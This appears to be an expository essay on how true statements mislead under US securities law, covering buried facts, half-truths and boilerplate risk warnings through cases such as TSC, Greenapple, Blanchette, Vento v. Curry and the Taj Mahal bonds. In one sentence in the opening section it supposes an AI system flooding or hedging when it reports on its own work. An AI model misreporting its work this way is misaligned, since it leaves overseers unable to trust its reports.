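# Buried facts, boilerplate warnings and legal limits on deceptive over-disclosure

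## How true statements can mislead: the legal background

Under American securities and consumer law, a speaker can be liable for deceiving people using only true statements. Courts have had particular trouble with two ways of doing this, mostly in disputes between companies and their investors. One is flooding, or disclosing so much that readers are unlikely to notice the fact that matters. The other is hedging, or qualifying a claim so vaguely or generically that nobody can ever show it to be false. Anyone with a duty to disclose can do either, including an AI system that has to report on its own work.

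Suppose a maker of water pumps publishes a 300-page annual report. The opening letter describes a record year. A sentence on page 214, in a note about leases, discloses that the customer who buys most of the pumps will stop buying in March. The report contains no false statement and technically leaves nothing out. Now suppose a second company forecasts that its sales will double and adds that actual results may differ because of economic conditions, competition and other factors beyond its control. The same warning would suit a bakery or a shipping line, so investors learn nothing from it about how shaky this forecast is. But if sales halve, the company can say that it warned everyone.

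A law against false statements alone would not cover either company, as the Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) shows. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he told a firm collecting the debt for the government that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. A jury convicted him under a statute that prohibits "any false statement" made to influence certain government agencies, and the lower courts upheld the conviction because his words were at least misleading. The justices unanimously sent the case back because the statute prohibits only false statements, and a misleading statement can be true. One of their examples is a surgeon who truthfully claims to have performed an operation a hundred times but does not mention that 99 of the patients died. Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted the statute used against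 Thompson with others, including securities law, in which Congress had explicitly prohibited misleading statements as well.

### Three provisions and the fault each requires

Rule 10b-5 is the broadest of the securities provisions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued it under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), applies to any person and to any purchase or sale of a security, so it covers press releases and remarks on conference calls as well as formal filings. Two of its clauses forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. Clause (b) forbids untrue statements of material fact, as well as omissions of material fact that make the speaker's statements misleading "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made." The rule also requires scienter,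 or a guilty state of mind, so a plaintiff has to show that the defendant meant to deceive or, as the appeals courts generally read the requirement, was reckless about it.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies only to the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before it sells securities to the public. Buyers can sue if any part of the statement contained an untrue statement of material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the law required, even if the omission made nothing else misleading. They need not prove intent. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, directors, underwriters and others can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the document was accurate and complete.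 The issuing company has no such defense. Buyers also don't have to show that they read the document, so courts will often have to consider how a misleading passage would have affected a hypothetical reader.

Rule 14a-9 covers proxy solicitations, in which management or someone else asks shareholders for authority to cast their votes. The main document is the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the vote. The Code of Federal Regulations' *False or misleading statements* prohibits statements in a solicitation that are false or misleading about a material fact. It also prohibits omitting a material fact needed to keep those statements from misleading, or to correct an earlier communication about the same vote that has become misleading. A neighboring rule, *Presentation of information in proxy statement*, requires the information to be "clearly presented" and grouped by subject,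 so the SEC regulates the arrangement of these documents as well as their content. Courts have not settled whether Rule 14a-9 requires intent. The Supreme Court left the question open in 1976 and again in 1991, in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg*, and several appeals courts have accepted negligence.

These differences in fault matter for buried facts because a document may be badly organized through either deceit or carelessness. If careless drafters scatter bad news so widely across a registration statement that no reasonable reader could piece it together, their company can be liable under section 11. Under Rule 10b-5, investors would have to show that someone intended the confusion or recklessly allowed it.

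### What counts as material

All three provisions depend on the word "material." Courts take its definition from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a Supreme Court case on Rule 14a-9. The Court extended that definition to Rule 10b-5 in 1988. National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC Industries from the founder and his family and placed five nominees on TSC's board of ten. The board approved a plan to liquidate TSC and sell all its assets to National in exchange for National's securities, and the National nominees who attended abstained. The two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement recommending the plan, and the shareholders approved it. Northway, one of those shareholders, sued over several facts the proxy statement omitted.

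The appeals court had sided with Northway, defining material facts as all those that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for every member of the Court who took part, thought this standard was too low. He wrote that an omitted fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider it important when deciding how to vote. It is enough that the fact would probably have carried real weight in the shareholder's deliberations, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that it would have changed anyone's vote. Marshall also described the test as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information made available. The total mix is all the information the reader has, and a fact's importance depends on what else is in it.

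Marshall wanted courts to resolve doubts about a fact's importance in favor of shareholders, whom the rule protects, because management controls what goes into the proxy statement and nobody can reconstruct after a vote how it would have gone with better information. But he stopped short of the appeals court's standard because liability can be enormous. If managers can lose a lawsuit over any fact that someone might have cared about, the safe course is to disclose everything. Their fear of liability, he wrote, might lead them "simply to bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information," which would hardly help anyone decide how to vote.

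In this account, managers disclose too much because the law gives them a motive to protect themselves, not necessarily because they want to hide anything. Marshall cited no evidence for the prediction, but his argument from incentives is plausible, since a rule that penalizes only omissions does nothing to discourage unnecessary disclosure. His remedy was to raise the threshold, which makes it safer for managers to leave trivia out. It does not penalize excessive disclosure, so a company that wants to hide something among trivial facts is no worse off than before.

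The Court applied the total mix test to the facts omitted from the proxy statement. Northway complained that the statement did not mention that National's president was chairman of TSC's board. The Court replied that it had "prominently" disclosed National's 34 percent stake, its five nominees and the positions they held at National. A shareholder would already know from those facts that National had influence over TSC, and the Court would not say that the missing title was so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree. Marshall added in a footnote that omitting the stake and the nominees would have made the document misleading as a matter of law.

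The second dispute was closer. The proxy statement reported that an investment bank had found the terms fair to TSC's shareholders, partly because they were getting a "substantial premium" over market prices. A shareholder could have calculated a premium of 22 percent on TSC's common stock from a table of prices four pages later. Part of the payment was in National warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The warrants were trading at $5.25, but the bank had valued them at about $3.50 to allow for the roughly 2.6 million new ones that the deal would add to the 487,000 already in existence. At $3.50, the premium on the common stock shrank to 2 percent. The appeals court said the companies "chose to publish the good news and omit the bad news."

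Marshall was less sure. TSC's share price had risen after the companies set the terms, possibly because of the deal, and at the earlier prices the premium was still 14 percent even with the lower value for the warrants. He left it to a jury or trial judge to decide whether shareholders would have used the later prices and whether the difference mattered.

The reasonable investor is an objective standard, so a court asks what inferences such a person would draw, and the actual plaintiff's beliefs do not settle the matter. Marshall called these "delicate assessments" and left them mostly to trial. He said little about what this investor is like. He would not assume that a shareholder reads only the bottom line of a bank's opinion, and the appeals court had imagined someone who turns four pages ahead and does a calculation. Neither description establishes how much further the investor would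 read. The phrase "made available" also leaves room for argument about the pump maker, whose bad news was available to anyone who reached page 214. In *TSC* the facts that protected the companies were prominent, so the Court did not have to decide whether obscure facts would have been enough.

### Silence, half-truths and paltering

A half-truth is a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out or how the speaker presents it. Under Rule 10b-5(b), a case can depend on whether a company told a half-truth or simply stayed silent. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024, involved a company that owned a bulk liquid storage business. The liquids it stored included a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent cap on sulfur in ships' fuel,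 to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules required the company to disclose known trends likely to affect its revenue, and that failing to do so could support a claim under Rule 10b-5.

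The Court unanimously held that a "pure omission" cannot support a claim under clause (b), even where the speaker had a duty to disclose. The clause covers omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so a claim requires a statement. In Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it. She also borrowed an example from contract law, in which a seller discloses that two new roads may run near a property but not that a third might cut through the middle of it.

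The example about the roads is awkward for the Court's own distinction, as Langevoort (2025) argues in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*. Suppose the SEC requires a company to list all known threats in a section of its report, and the company lists two but leaves out a third. An investor will infer that there are only two, just as the buyer of the land does. The government had made much the same argument to the justices, who replied that accepting it would read "statements made" out of the rule and make section 11's separate ban on omitting required facts pointless. That may be right about how the provisions fit together, but it does not answer Langevoort's point about what the reader ends up believing. He concedes to the Court that a company openly refusing to supply the required information would break the law without deceiving anyone.

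Flooding and hedging are hardly ever pure omissions, since a speaker who does either has said a great deal. It is harder to decide which of those words count as the misleading statement. The Supreme Court declined to say what "statements made" means or when a half-truth misleads. The lawyer J. Anthony Terrell (2024), in *"Half-Truths" and "Pure Omissions"*, asks whether the statement has to be one sentence or could be an entire section of a document. He doubts that a plaintiff could safely challenge a whole section without pointing to something specific in it, partly because Congress requires private complaints of securities fraud to identify each misleading statement and explain why it misleads. That requirement fits the pump maker's report poorly, because every sentence in the report is accurate and it is their arrangement that misleads.

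Psychologists call the deliberate version of this paltering, which Todd Rogers and colleagues define as "actively making truthful statements to create a mistaken impression." Langevoort quotes their definition and traces the category to Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser. Paltering includes deliberate half-truths and other misleading uses of true statements, and experiments have found that people tend to judge it less harshly than lying. A half-truth can be accidental, but paltering requires an intent to mislead. The pump maker's lawyers were paltering if they put the sentence in the note on leases because nobody reads notes on leases. It wasn't paltering if a clerk put it there because the customer also rented a warehouse from the company, though the investor who missed it is just as badly informed.

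## Facts disclosed but buried: utility prospectuses and merger proxies

Under the buried-facts doctrine, a disclosure is inadequate if the way it is placed or scattered in a document keeps a reasonable reader from understanding its importance. Federal judges developed the doctrine in the late 1960s and early 1970s, mostly in disputes over directors who had a personal interest in a merger they were recommending. In *Kohn v. American Metal Climax* (1970), a company had disclosed such conflicts in about 200 pages of dense legal and financial material, and the court held that the company should have highlighted them (Inquirer Business, *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation*, 2015). Since then, judges have often endorsed the doctrine but still ruled for the company.

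### An income item with no cash in it

Judge Meskill wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Greenapple v. Detroit Edison Company* (1980), a federal appeals case about an accounting item called the allowance for funds used during construction, or AFDC. A utility has to pay for a power plant years before the plant produces any electricity. It pays interest on borrowed money and gives up what its own money could have earned elsewhere. Regulators regarded both as part of the cost of the plant and wanted the plant's future customers to bear that cost.

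The Federal Power Commission therefore required a roundabout accounting entry. Suppose a utility pays $10 million in interest on construction loans in a year. It deducts the $10 million as an expense, then adds $10 million back as "other income" and raises the recorded cost of the plant by the same amount. Once the plant is running, the utility writes off that cost year by year and charges higher rates to recover it. The utility also counts an estimated return on its own money tied up in the project as "other income." None of this income is cash, so the company cannot pay dividends with it.

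Detroit Edison was building heavily, and its allowance for funds used during construction (AFDC), a noncash item, grew from 11 percent of the net income available to common shareholders in 1967 to 46 percent in the year to June 1972. That September the company offered shares to the public, and Emily Greenapple bought 200. She sued after they fell in value, eventually relying only on section 11 of the Securities Act, which does not require intent. She argued that the prospectus, the sales document for the shares, would lead readers to mistake AFDC for cash. People buy utility shares mainly for the dividends, so a reader who made that mistake would overestimate the company's ability to keep paying them. She did not dispute the company's arithmetic, and federal rules required the entry.

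Meskill accepted that a company can violate section 11 even with accurate figures if its "method of presentation obscures or distorts the significance of material facts." He wrote that a prospectus goes to both professional analysts and "untutored lay persons," so the company must avoid "submerging a material fact in a flood of collateral data" as well as treating the fact too casually. Readers must be able to see that the fact matters and how it relates to the rest of the company's condition. Meskill had almost no section 11 precedents on misleading presentation to guide him.

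Detroit Edison won anyway. It had explained AFDC in a note at the foot of the income statement, where it described the item as a "net cost" and listed the rising percentages. On page 4 it repeated the rise from 11 to 46 percent and warned that "a major portion" of the dividend was coming from sources other than operating income. SEC staff had suggested much of the note's wording. The company had also compared 129 utility prospectuses from the period and found that the great majority explained AFDC less fully than its own did. Greenapple offered nothing to contradict this.

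Meskill conceded that the disclosure could have been better. The company had mistakenly counted AFDC as cash when it predicted that it would raise 25 percent of its construction money internally. The correct figure was about 18 percent, a difference Meskill thought immaterial. He wrote that courts had to imagine a "reasonable, not schizophrenic, investor," and he doubted that anyone sophisticated enough to care about cash flow would be unable to follow the note.

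Chief Judge Irving Kaufman dissented, pointing out that Detroit Edison had never written that AFDC was not cash, even though SEC staff had advised it to use the words "non-cash earnings." The company's chief accountant and the partner who certified its accounts admitted that this fact was missing from the note and from a later table showing where the company's funds came from. The table reported $169.4 million from operations, which would have been about $138 million without AFDC. To find this out, Kaufman wrote, a reader would have to recognize AFDC as a non-cash item, subtract it, and compare the result with the dividends reported on another page. He thought readers should not be expected to perform such "gymnastics" and would have put "the risk of ambiguity upon those who create it."

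Kaufman has the better argument on the facts. The percentages were hard to miss, but Detroit Edison called AFDC "non-operating income," a term that also covers interest on investments, which, unlike AFDC, a company receives in cash. Meskill also began with an audience that included untutored people but ended by finding it enough that "the diligent investor" could appreciate what AFDC meant. The comparison with other prospectuses shows that Detroit Edison's was no more obscure than others in its industry, but all of them may have been hard to understand.

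### Emphasis, context and later letters

In *Isquith v. Middle South Utilities, Inc.* (1988), another utility case, the trial judge refused to consider how the facts were presented, and an appeals court corrected him in an opinion by Judge King. Middle South, a holding company for power utilities in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was building nuclear plants. The cost of one rose from an expected $230 million to about $3 billion, and the cost of another rose from $600 million to $3.29 billion. State regulators doubted that the region needed so much electricity, and in the summer of 1985 they began refusing the rate increases that Middle South's subsidiaries needed to cover the cost. Middle South's share price fell from $12 to about $9 in a week, and soon afterward the company skipped a dividend. Investors sued over more than forty passages in twelve documents. They complained, for example,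 that the company had stressed a rise in peak demand for electricity and played down a fall in overall demand.

The trial judge dismissed the case in a four-page order. He thought the investors were objecting to how the company had spoken, and he ruled that "[e]mphasizing and glossing do not create liability." King held that the ruling was wrong under both section 11 and Rule 10b-5, because courts had long read disclosures in context.

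Her best example is the word "transitional." Middle South had said it expected high reserves of generating capacity "during a transitional period," and the investors took this to mean the surplus would be brief. The trial judge replied that "transition" does not connote brevity. In the same report, however, the company described the transition as a change from oil and gas to nuclear power and coal, and said it had cut its dependence on oil from 47 percent to 2 percent in four years. Someone who read those passages together might well have expected the surplus to end soon. King left it to the trial court to decide whether the phrase was misleading. But if the surrounding text can give a word a meaning it lacks in the dictionary, judges cannot separate what a company disclosed from how it arranged the disclosure.

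King then set out a method in which the judge compares what the law required the company to disclose, and where, when and how, with what the company actually did. Before buying shares, the pump maker's investors needed to be told that its main customer was leaving, in a form that would let them connect this with the record year in the opening letter. The company did disclose the fact, and may have done so in time, but not in the right way and probably not in the right place. King added that a jury normally makes this kind of comparison. A judge can rule for the company without a trial only if the disclosure is so obvious that reasonable people could not disagree.

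The trial judge could not have made this comparison, because Middle South had given him only two to eight pages from each of its documents. A judge who sees only the page with the bad news cannot tell whether a reader would have found that page. King sent the case back for a fuller analysis without deciding whether the company had misled anyone.

For Rule 10b-5 she relied on her own court's earlier decision in *Smallwood v. Pearl Brewing Company* (1974), written by Judge Wisdom. In that case, a company may have buried a fact months after disclosing it. Pearl, a Texas brewer, had agreed in 1969 to merge into Southdown. Pearl's shareholders would receive Southdown preferred stock and could sell up to 45 percent of it to a group of underwriters for $45 a share. Southdown had to get a firm commitment from the underwriters before the merger, but Pearl's board could waive this condition.

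In August the shareholders received a proxy statement that mentioned the underwriting several times, but the waiver power appeared only in the merger agreement, which Pearl attached as an appendix. The shareholders approved the merger in September. In November Southdown sent them instructions for selling their shares. These were written as though the underwriters were certain to buy, and did not mention that the board could go ahead without them. Within weeks Southdown's share price fell sharply and the underwriters withdrew. A controlling shareholder of Southdown bought the deposited shares instead. Joe Smallwood, who had missed the deadline to deposit his shares, sued.

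Wisdom accepted the jury's finding that the August disclosure was adequate. The first sentence of the proxy statement referred readers to the merger agreement. Nobody had reason to expect the waiver to matter, because an investment bank had confirmed that the underwriting was feasible. "It is, of course, impossible to emphasize everything," he wrote. In the earlier buried-facts cases, the importance of the hidden facts was already apparent when the companies mailed their documents.

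But he did not accept that the August appendix automatically excused the silence in November, because "later correspondence may act to bury facts previously disclosed." Each new letter can add a recommendation or repeat a promise until the old warning carries little weight. A company must therefore reassess its disclosures whenever it asks shareholders for a new decision. It need not repeat every material fact, since earlier emphasis or wide press coverage may be enough.

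Smallwood lost because he had not asked the jury to decide whether the defendants were at fault, and Wisdom required more than negligence. King later tightened Wisdom's test, which depended partly on what a company should reasonably have anticipated. That sounded to her like a negligence standard, and the Supreme Court had since ruled out liability for negligence under Rule 10b-5. A company that carelessly buries an old disclosure under optimistic new letters therefore does not violate the rule.

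### Voting rights on the next-to-last page

Shareholders did better before Judge Steel in *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester Co.* (1977), where the company had contradicted the buried fact elsewhere in the same document. Since 1844 the charter of a small New England railroad had limited the power of large shareholders. A shareholder had one vote per share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that. The trustees of Penn Central, a bankrupt railroad, owned 9,551 of the 35,000 shares but could cast only about 525 votes. In July 1976 a Delaware court struck down the limits and gave every share one vote, which gave the trustees more than a quarter of the voting power.

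The railroad's managers were on bad terms with the trustees and moved quickly to restore the limits. They took an inactive subsidiary whose charter contained the old voting scale and offered railroad shareholders 20 of its shares for each share they held. If everyone accepted, the trustees would have about 3 percent of the subsidiary's votes, while the managers and directors, who owned far fewer shares, would have more than 5 percent.

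On page 3 of the prospectus, the company wrote that the new shares would carry "protective voting provisions similar to those presently applicable" to the old ones. That was untrue, because the court had just voided the old provisions. On page 51, the company described the voting scale in the railroad's charter, again without mentioning the ruling. Steel agreed that this passage was literally true, since the words were still in the charter, but he found it "highly misleading." The company had mentioned the ruling in a footnote on page 4, which did not explain the result, and in a sentence on page 7 about the voided provisions. But it did not explain that each railroad share now had one vote until a note to the financial statements on the next-to-last page, and Steel held that it had buried this information.

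The company tried to correct the prospectus by sending shareholders a letter that described their voting rights accurately, while they still had time to withdraw their shares. Steel found the letter inadequate because it did not identify the errors in the prospectus, which left shareholders to work out which of two inconsistent accounts to believe. He temporarily stopped the exchange, though he allowed that the errors might have been inadvertent. He also demanded more of these defendants because they ran both companies, so nobody was arguing against the offer as someone would in a contested one.

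Later in 1977 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling on voting rights in *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker*. Chief Justice Herrmann's opinion upheld the old limits, so the fact that the company had buried was no longer true. Steel's decision still makes sense, because the shareholders had to choose while the ruling was in force and the appeal was pending, and they needed to know what they were giving up then. Wisdom had used the same reasoning to excuse Pearl for not foreseeing that its waiver would matter.

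A company can also bury a fact by splitting it up. In *National Home Products v. Gray* (1976), which Inquirer Business also describes, a tobacco company disclosed on page 20 of its proxy statement that it had sued its former president. It disclosed on page 10 that the suit was about a loss of tobacco inventory. The amount of the loss, $936,000, appeared only in a separate 40-page financial statement. The court found a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder reading through 80 pages would fail to connect the three facts.

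### Scattered roles and a hidden owner

Shareholders made a similar complaint about scattered facts in *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc.* (1986) and lost, in an opinion by Judge Wald. In 1982 three Middle Eastern investors, acting through a chain of holding companies, bought nearly all the common stock of Financial General, a bank holding company. They then offered $28 in cash for each of the remaining Class A shares, on condition that two-thirds of those shares voted to accept. The offer passed fairly narrowly, with 70.6 percent. Financial General's directors had approved the deal. Their chairman was the lawyer Clark Clifford, and his law partner Robert Altman was also on the board. Both men were also directors and officers of the investors' companies, and their firm represented the investors.

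Irving Kas and his daughter argued that the company had split up this information across the proxy statement. Altman appeared on page 14, Clifford mainly on page 15 and their law firm on page 16. Some of their positions as officers of the investors' companies appeared only in annexes. Wald had no doubt that the double roles mattered to shareholders. But she held that a disclosure fails under the buried-facts doctrine only if there is "some conceivable danger" that a reasonable shareholder would not connect the scattered facts and understand what they mean together.

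She found no such danger here. The company had described all ten directors in alphabetical order over two pages and introduced Clifford as a representative of the investors. At least half the directors had ties to the investors, and grouping Clifford's and Altman's roles together would have made that harder to see. A shareholder who missed one title in the annexes would still have known which side the two men were on. The company also did not have to label the situation a "potential conflict of interest," because anyone could see that it was one.

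Wald's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but there may have been a much larger secret. In July 1991, regulators seized the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), and the Federal Reserve (1991) brought an enforcement action based on evidence that BCCI had secretly arranged to acquire shares in several American banking companies in its customers' names. One of these companies was the top holding company in the chain that had bought Financial General. The people named in the action included Kamal Adham and Faisal Saud al-Fulaij, two of the three investors in Wald's opinion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *BCCI Used U.S. Bank for Fraud, British Officials Claim*, the Bank of England asserted that the prominent Middle Eastern buyers had been BCCI's "nominees" all along and had taken fees for helping to conceal its growing control. The Federal Reserve (1998) announced that Clifford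 and Altman had settled the proceedings against them without admitting the allegations.

If the regulators were right, a shareholder could have read the whole proxy statement, connected every title in it and still been wrong about who controlled the bank. The buried-facts doctrine could not have caught this, because judges applying it ask whether readers would put together the facts a company has disclosed, and the most important fact was not in the proxy statement. The ordinary rules against false statements and omissions cover a hidden owner, but nobody can enforce them until someone discovers the owner. Careful disclosure of the lawyers' roles may even have reassured people that the company was being open about conflicts.

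It is less certain how much the secret would have mattered to shareholders who were cashing out. The largest of them, Eugene Casey, held about 30 percent of the Class A shares and had agreed that $28 was fair. He testified that one reason he took the money was that he had never met the buyers and "didn't know what kind of people they are," so knowing more might not have changed his mind.

### Delaware: footnotes, exhibits and other people's filings

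In Delaware, shareholders can claim that directors breached their fiduciary duties by asking for a vote without disclosing the material facts. The state's Court of Chancery first applied the buried-facts doctrine to such claims in 1985, borrowing it from the federal cases. Shareholders seldom invoke the doctrine there, and they lost most of the cases that Greco discusses in *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2017).

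In *TCG Securities v. Southern Union* (1990), a company had disclosed pending litigation in a footnote to its proxy statement. The court would not treat every footnote as a burial, because the question was "not logically susceptible to a bright line test." It distinguished *Blanchette*, where the late note had "radically changed" what that company had written in the main text. Southern Union had also discussed the litigation in the body of its annual report, which it attached to the proxy statement and cross-referenced throughout.

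In *Cinerama v. Technicolor* (1991), directors had committed their shares to a related purchase agreement, and the company listed each director's holdings only in an exhibit. The court thought anyone who wanted the exact numbers would naturally turn to the exhibits. It also reworded the test, writing that a disclosure is inadequate only if there is a "reasonable danger" that a shareholder would miss how the scattered facts relate to each other and what they mean as a whole.

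Taken literally, Wald's wording is much more favorable to shareholders, because it is nearly always conceivable that a reasonable person will miss something. In practice the difference is small. Wald wrote that there "must be" a conceivable danger, so plaintiffs have to show one, but showing it may not be enough to win. When she applied her test, she looked for a "realistic danger," which is hard to distinguish from a reasonable one. Shareholders lost under both wordings. In *National Home Products* the court asked about a substantial likelihood, which sounds like the strictest of the three tests, and still found the proxy statement defective. In all three cases, the facts seem to have mattered more than the wording of the test.

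A bright-line rule would be easier to apply, but a good one is hard to devise. If courts banned footnotes for material facts, they would condemn the harmless note in *TCG*. If they accepted disclosure anywhere in the document, they would approve the disclosure in *Blanchette*. And if they required every material fact to appear at the front, companies would create there the avalanche of information that Justice Marshall feared in *TSC*.

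Two Delaware rulings from March 2017 seem to conflict. One of them, Chancellor Bouchard's decision in *Vento v. Curry* (2017), concerned a telecommunications company, Consolidated, that planned to buy another, FairPoint, by issuing new shares, which Consolidated's shareholders had to approve. Consolidated's main financial adviser, the bank Morgan Stanley, had given an opinion that the deal was fair. The bank would earn $13 million if the deal closed, and its affiliate was also lending part of the $935 million that the deal required. Consolidated disclosed only that the bank "will receive additional fees" for the financing, without giving an amount.

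Its directors argued that a shareholder could work out the amount. On page 128 of the 248-page registration statement, a table of balance-sheet adjustments included $14.025 million in "financing commitment fees" for all the lenders. About 100 pages into a separate filing from the previous December, a letter showed that Morgan Stanley's affiliate was providing 40 percent of the financing. So the shareholder could multiply:

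0.40 × $14.025 million = $5.61 million, or about $5.6 million

Bouchard replied that even a shareholder who found both numbers would only be guessing. The calculation assumes that the lenders split the fees in proportion to their loans, but Morgan Stanley was the lead adviser and might have negotiated a larger share. The lenders and Consolidated had also amended the December letter twice since that filing. He wrote that shareholders should not have to go on a "scavenger hunt." They would expect to find everything material about the adviser's conflicts "in plain English in one place," such as the paragraph where Consolidated had already disclosed the $13 million. He blocked the vote until five days after the company disclosed the amount there.

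Consolidated disclosed a figure of $7 million the same day, according to Langston (2017) in *Assessing Financial Advisor Compensation Disclosure Following Vento v. Curry*. That is a quarter more than the directors' calculation gave. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because Bouchard had ordered the company to include every kind of financing fee and the $14.025 million covered only commitment fees. Even so, the gap supports his point, because a shareholder who did the arithmetic correctly would still not have known what Morgan Stanley stood to earn from the financing.

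The shareholders then approved the deal overwhelmingly and on schedule, which suggests that the correction did Consolidated very little harm. The fee may still have been material, since under *TSC* a fact can be material without changing the result.

Two weeks earlier, in *In re Columbia Pipeline Group Stockholder Litigation*, the same court had dismissed a complaint about another adviser. Goldman Sachs advised Columbia on its sale while owning a stake in the buyer, and Columbia did not tell its shareholders about the stake. The court held that it was enough for Goldman to have listed the stake in its own Form 13F, the form on which large investment managers report their holdings to the SEC. That filing was 319 pages, longer than Consolidated's registration statement.

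Greco reconciles the decisions in two ways. Goldman owned more of its client than of the buyer, so the court saw no material conflict for Columbia to disclose. He also suggests that shareholders who want to know what an adviser owns can reasonably look at its latest Form 13F. The first explanation is much stronger, because a company cannot bury a fact it had no duty to disclose. The second would be hard to defend if the stake had been important. A shareholder would already have to suspect the conflict to look for it in a bank's list of investments, and Bouchard refused to expect shareholders to do that much work even with Consolidated's own filings.

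### What the decisions turn on

Judges expect companies to disclose more important facts more prominently. Losing a vote or relying on an adviser with a large stake in the outcome is central to a shareholder's decision, while the exact number of shares each director has committed is a detail. But companies can usually dispute how important a fact is, and hindsight makes importance harder to judge. Pearl's waiver power, for example, seemed like a technicality in August but determined what happened to the shareholders in December.

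Distance matters most when the disclosed fact corrects something the company has said elsewhere. Detroit Edison put its note at the foot of the income statement it explained. The railroad put a false summary near the start of its document and the correction near the end, so readers who stopped early would have believed the opposite of the truth.

Cross-references and footnotes can make up for the distance between related disclosures if they make clear what readers will find. Southern Union's repeated cross-references helped it. The railroad's footnote on page 4 didn't help the railroad, because it mentioned a court decision but left out what the court had decided. Greco advises companies that rely on another filing to name it and explain what shareholders can learn from it.

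Judges also ask where a reader with a particular question would look for the answer. Someone wondering what Morgan Stanley would earn would start with the paragraph on its fees. This is probably the most useful test for anyone writing a disclosure, because they can apply it before publishing. It also depends more than the other tests on a judge's own idea of how people read, and Meskill and Kaufman disagreed about readers of the same prospectus. The pump maker's case would be easier, because nobody looks in a note about leases to learn whether the company is about to lose its biggest customer. One sentence in the opening letter would have been enough to tell readers.

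## The Trump Taj Mahal bonds and the bespeaks-caution doctrine

Even an honest, careful company can make a forecast that turns out wrong, and courts have tried to keep investors from suing over every missed target. Federal judges developed the bespeaks-caution doctrine, under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast or opinion. Companies had little else to rely on. The SEC had adopted rules to protect forecasts in 1979, but defendants and courts rarely used them, according to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*.

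The doctrine's best-known case, *In Re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, concerns the bonds that paid for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The trial judge, John Gerry (1992), traced the phrase "bespeaks caution" to a footnote in *Polin v. Conductron* (1977). Conductron had written in an annual report that it "expected" better results and saw a "possibility" of breaking even soon. An appeals court thought these terms "bespeak caution in outlook" and fell far short of a promise. In *Luce v. Edelstein* (1986), another appeals court used the phrase about an offering document that projected cash and tax benefits but elsewhere called the projections "necessarily speculative." The judges rejected the complaint about the projections but let the investors pursue a claim that the defendants had knowingly made false promises.

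*Luce* went further than the Conductron case, in which the court held the company only to the weak claim it had made. After *Luce*, a company could make a strong claim and weaken it in another sentence. Five federal appeals courts adopted the bespeaks-caution doctrine in the thirteen months before Gerry ruled.

### The bonds and the warnings

In November 1988 Trump and his companies sold the public $675 million of bonds to buy, finish and open the Taj Mahal, a partly built casino hotel in Atlantic City, New Jersey. The bonds paid 14 percent interest when good corporate bonds paid about 9 percent. The project would cost $805 million, including the first fifteen months of interest. Trump contributed $75 million, or about 9 percent, and most of the rest was debt. An owner's money takes the first losses, so the bondholders had little protection if the casino did badly.

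The bond money went to a partnership between Trump and one of his companies. On page 28 of the prospectus, the partnership wrote that it believed the casino's income "will be sufficient to cover all of its debt service," both interest and principal. Bondholders sued after learning that the casino was heading for bankruptcy. They claimed the partnership had not honestly believed its statement about income and had no reasonable basis for it.

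But the partnership had started warning investors twenty pages earlier, in a section called "Special Considerations," and had put a bold notice on the first page telling them to read it. The first interest payment that the Taj Mahal would have to make from its own earnings fell due before summer, when Atlantic City's casinos earned most. The casino had no operating history. It would have about twice the space of many of its rivals, and nobody had run anything that large in the city. The partnership wrote that, for these reasons, it could not assure investors that the casino would bring in enough cash to pay its debts.

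The prospectus also described competition as "intense" and counted twelve casinos in the city, some of them expanding. It predicted that casino win per square foot would fall in 1990, partly because the Taj Mahal was opening. (Casino win is what gamblers lose, before the casino pays its expenses.) It warned that if the partnership defaulted before finishing the building, a foreclosure sale would not raise enough to repay the bonds. Right after the sentence about debt service, the partnership wrote that it could give no assurance that results would meet its expectations.

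Some of this is boilerplate, such as the partnership's warning that success would depend on "financial, business, competitive, regulatory and other factors," which is true of any business. But the warning about the first payment applied only to this casino and these bonds. The prediction about casino win was even more unusual, because the partnership forecast that its own opening would help lower the industry's earnings per square foot.

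### From context to immateriality

Gerry dismissed the case without a trial. Judge Edward Becker (1993) upheld the dismissal in *In Re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, writing for an appeals panel that included Samuel Alito, later a Supreme Court justice. At this stage a judge generally has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations. Becker agreed with the bondholders that a forecast can be a misrepresentation if the speaker does not genuinely and reasonably believe it, but he ruled against them because he thought any misrepresentation here was not material.

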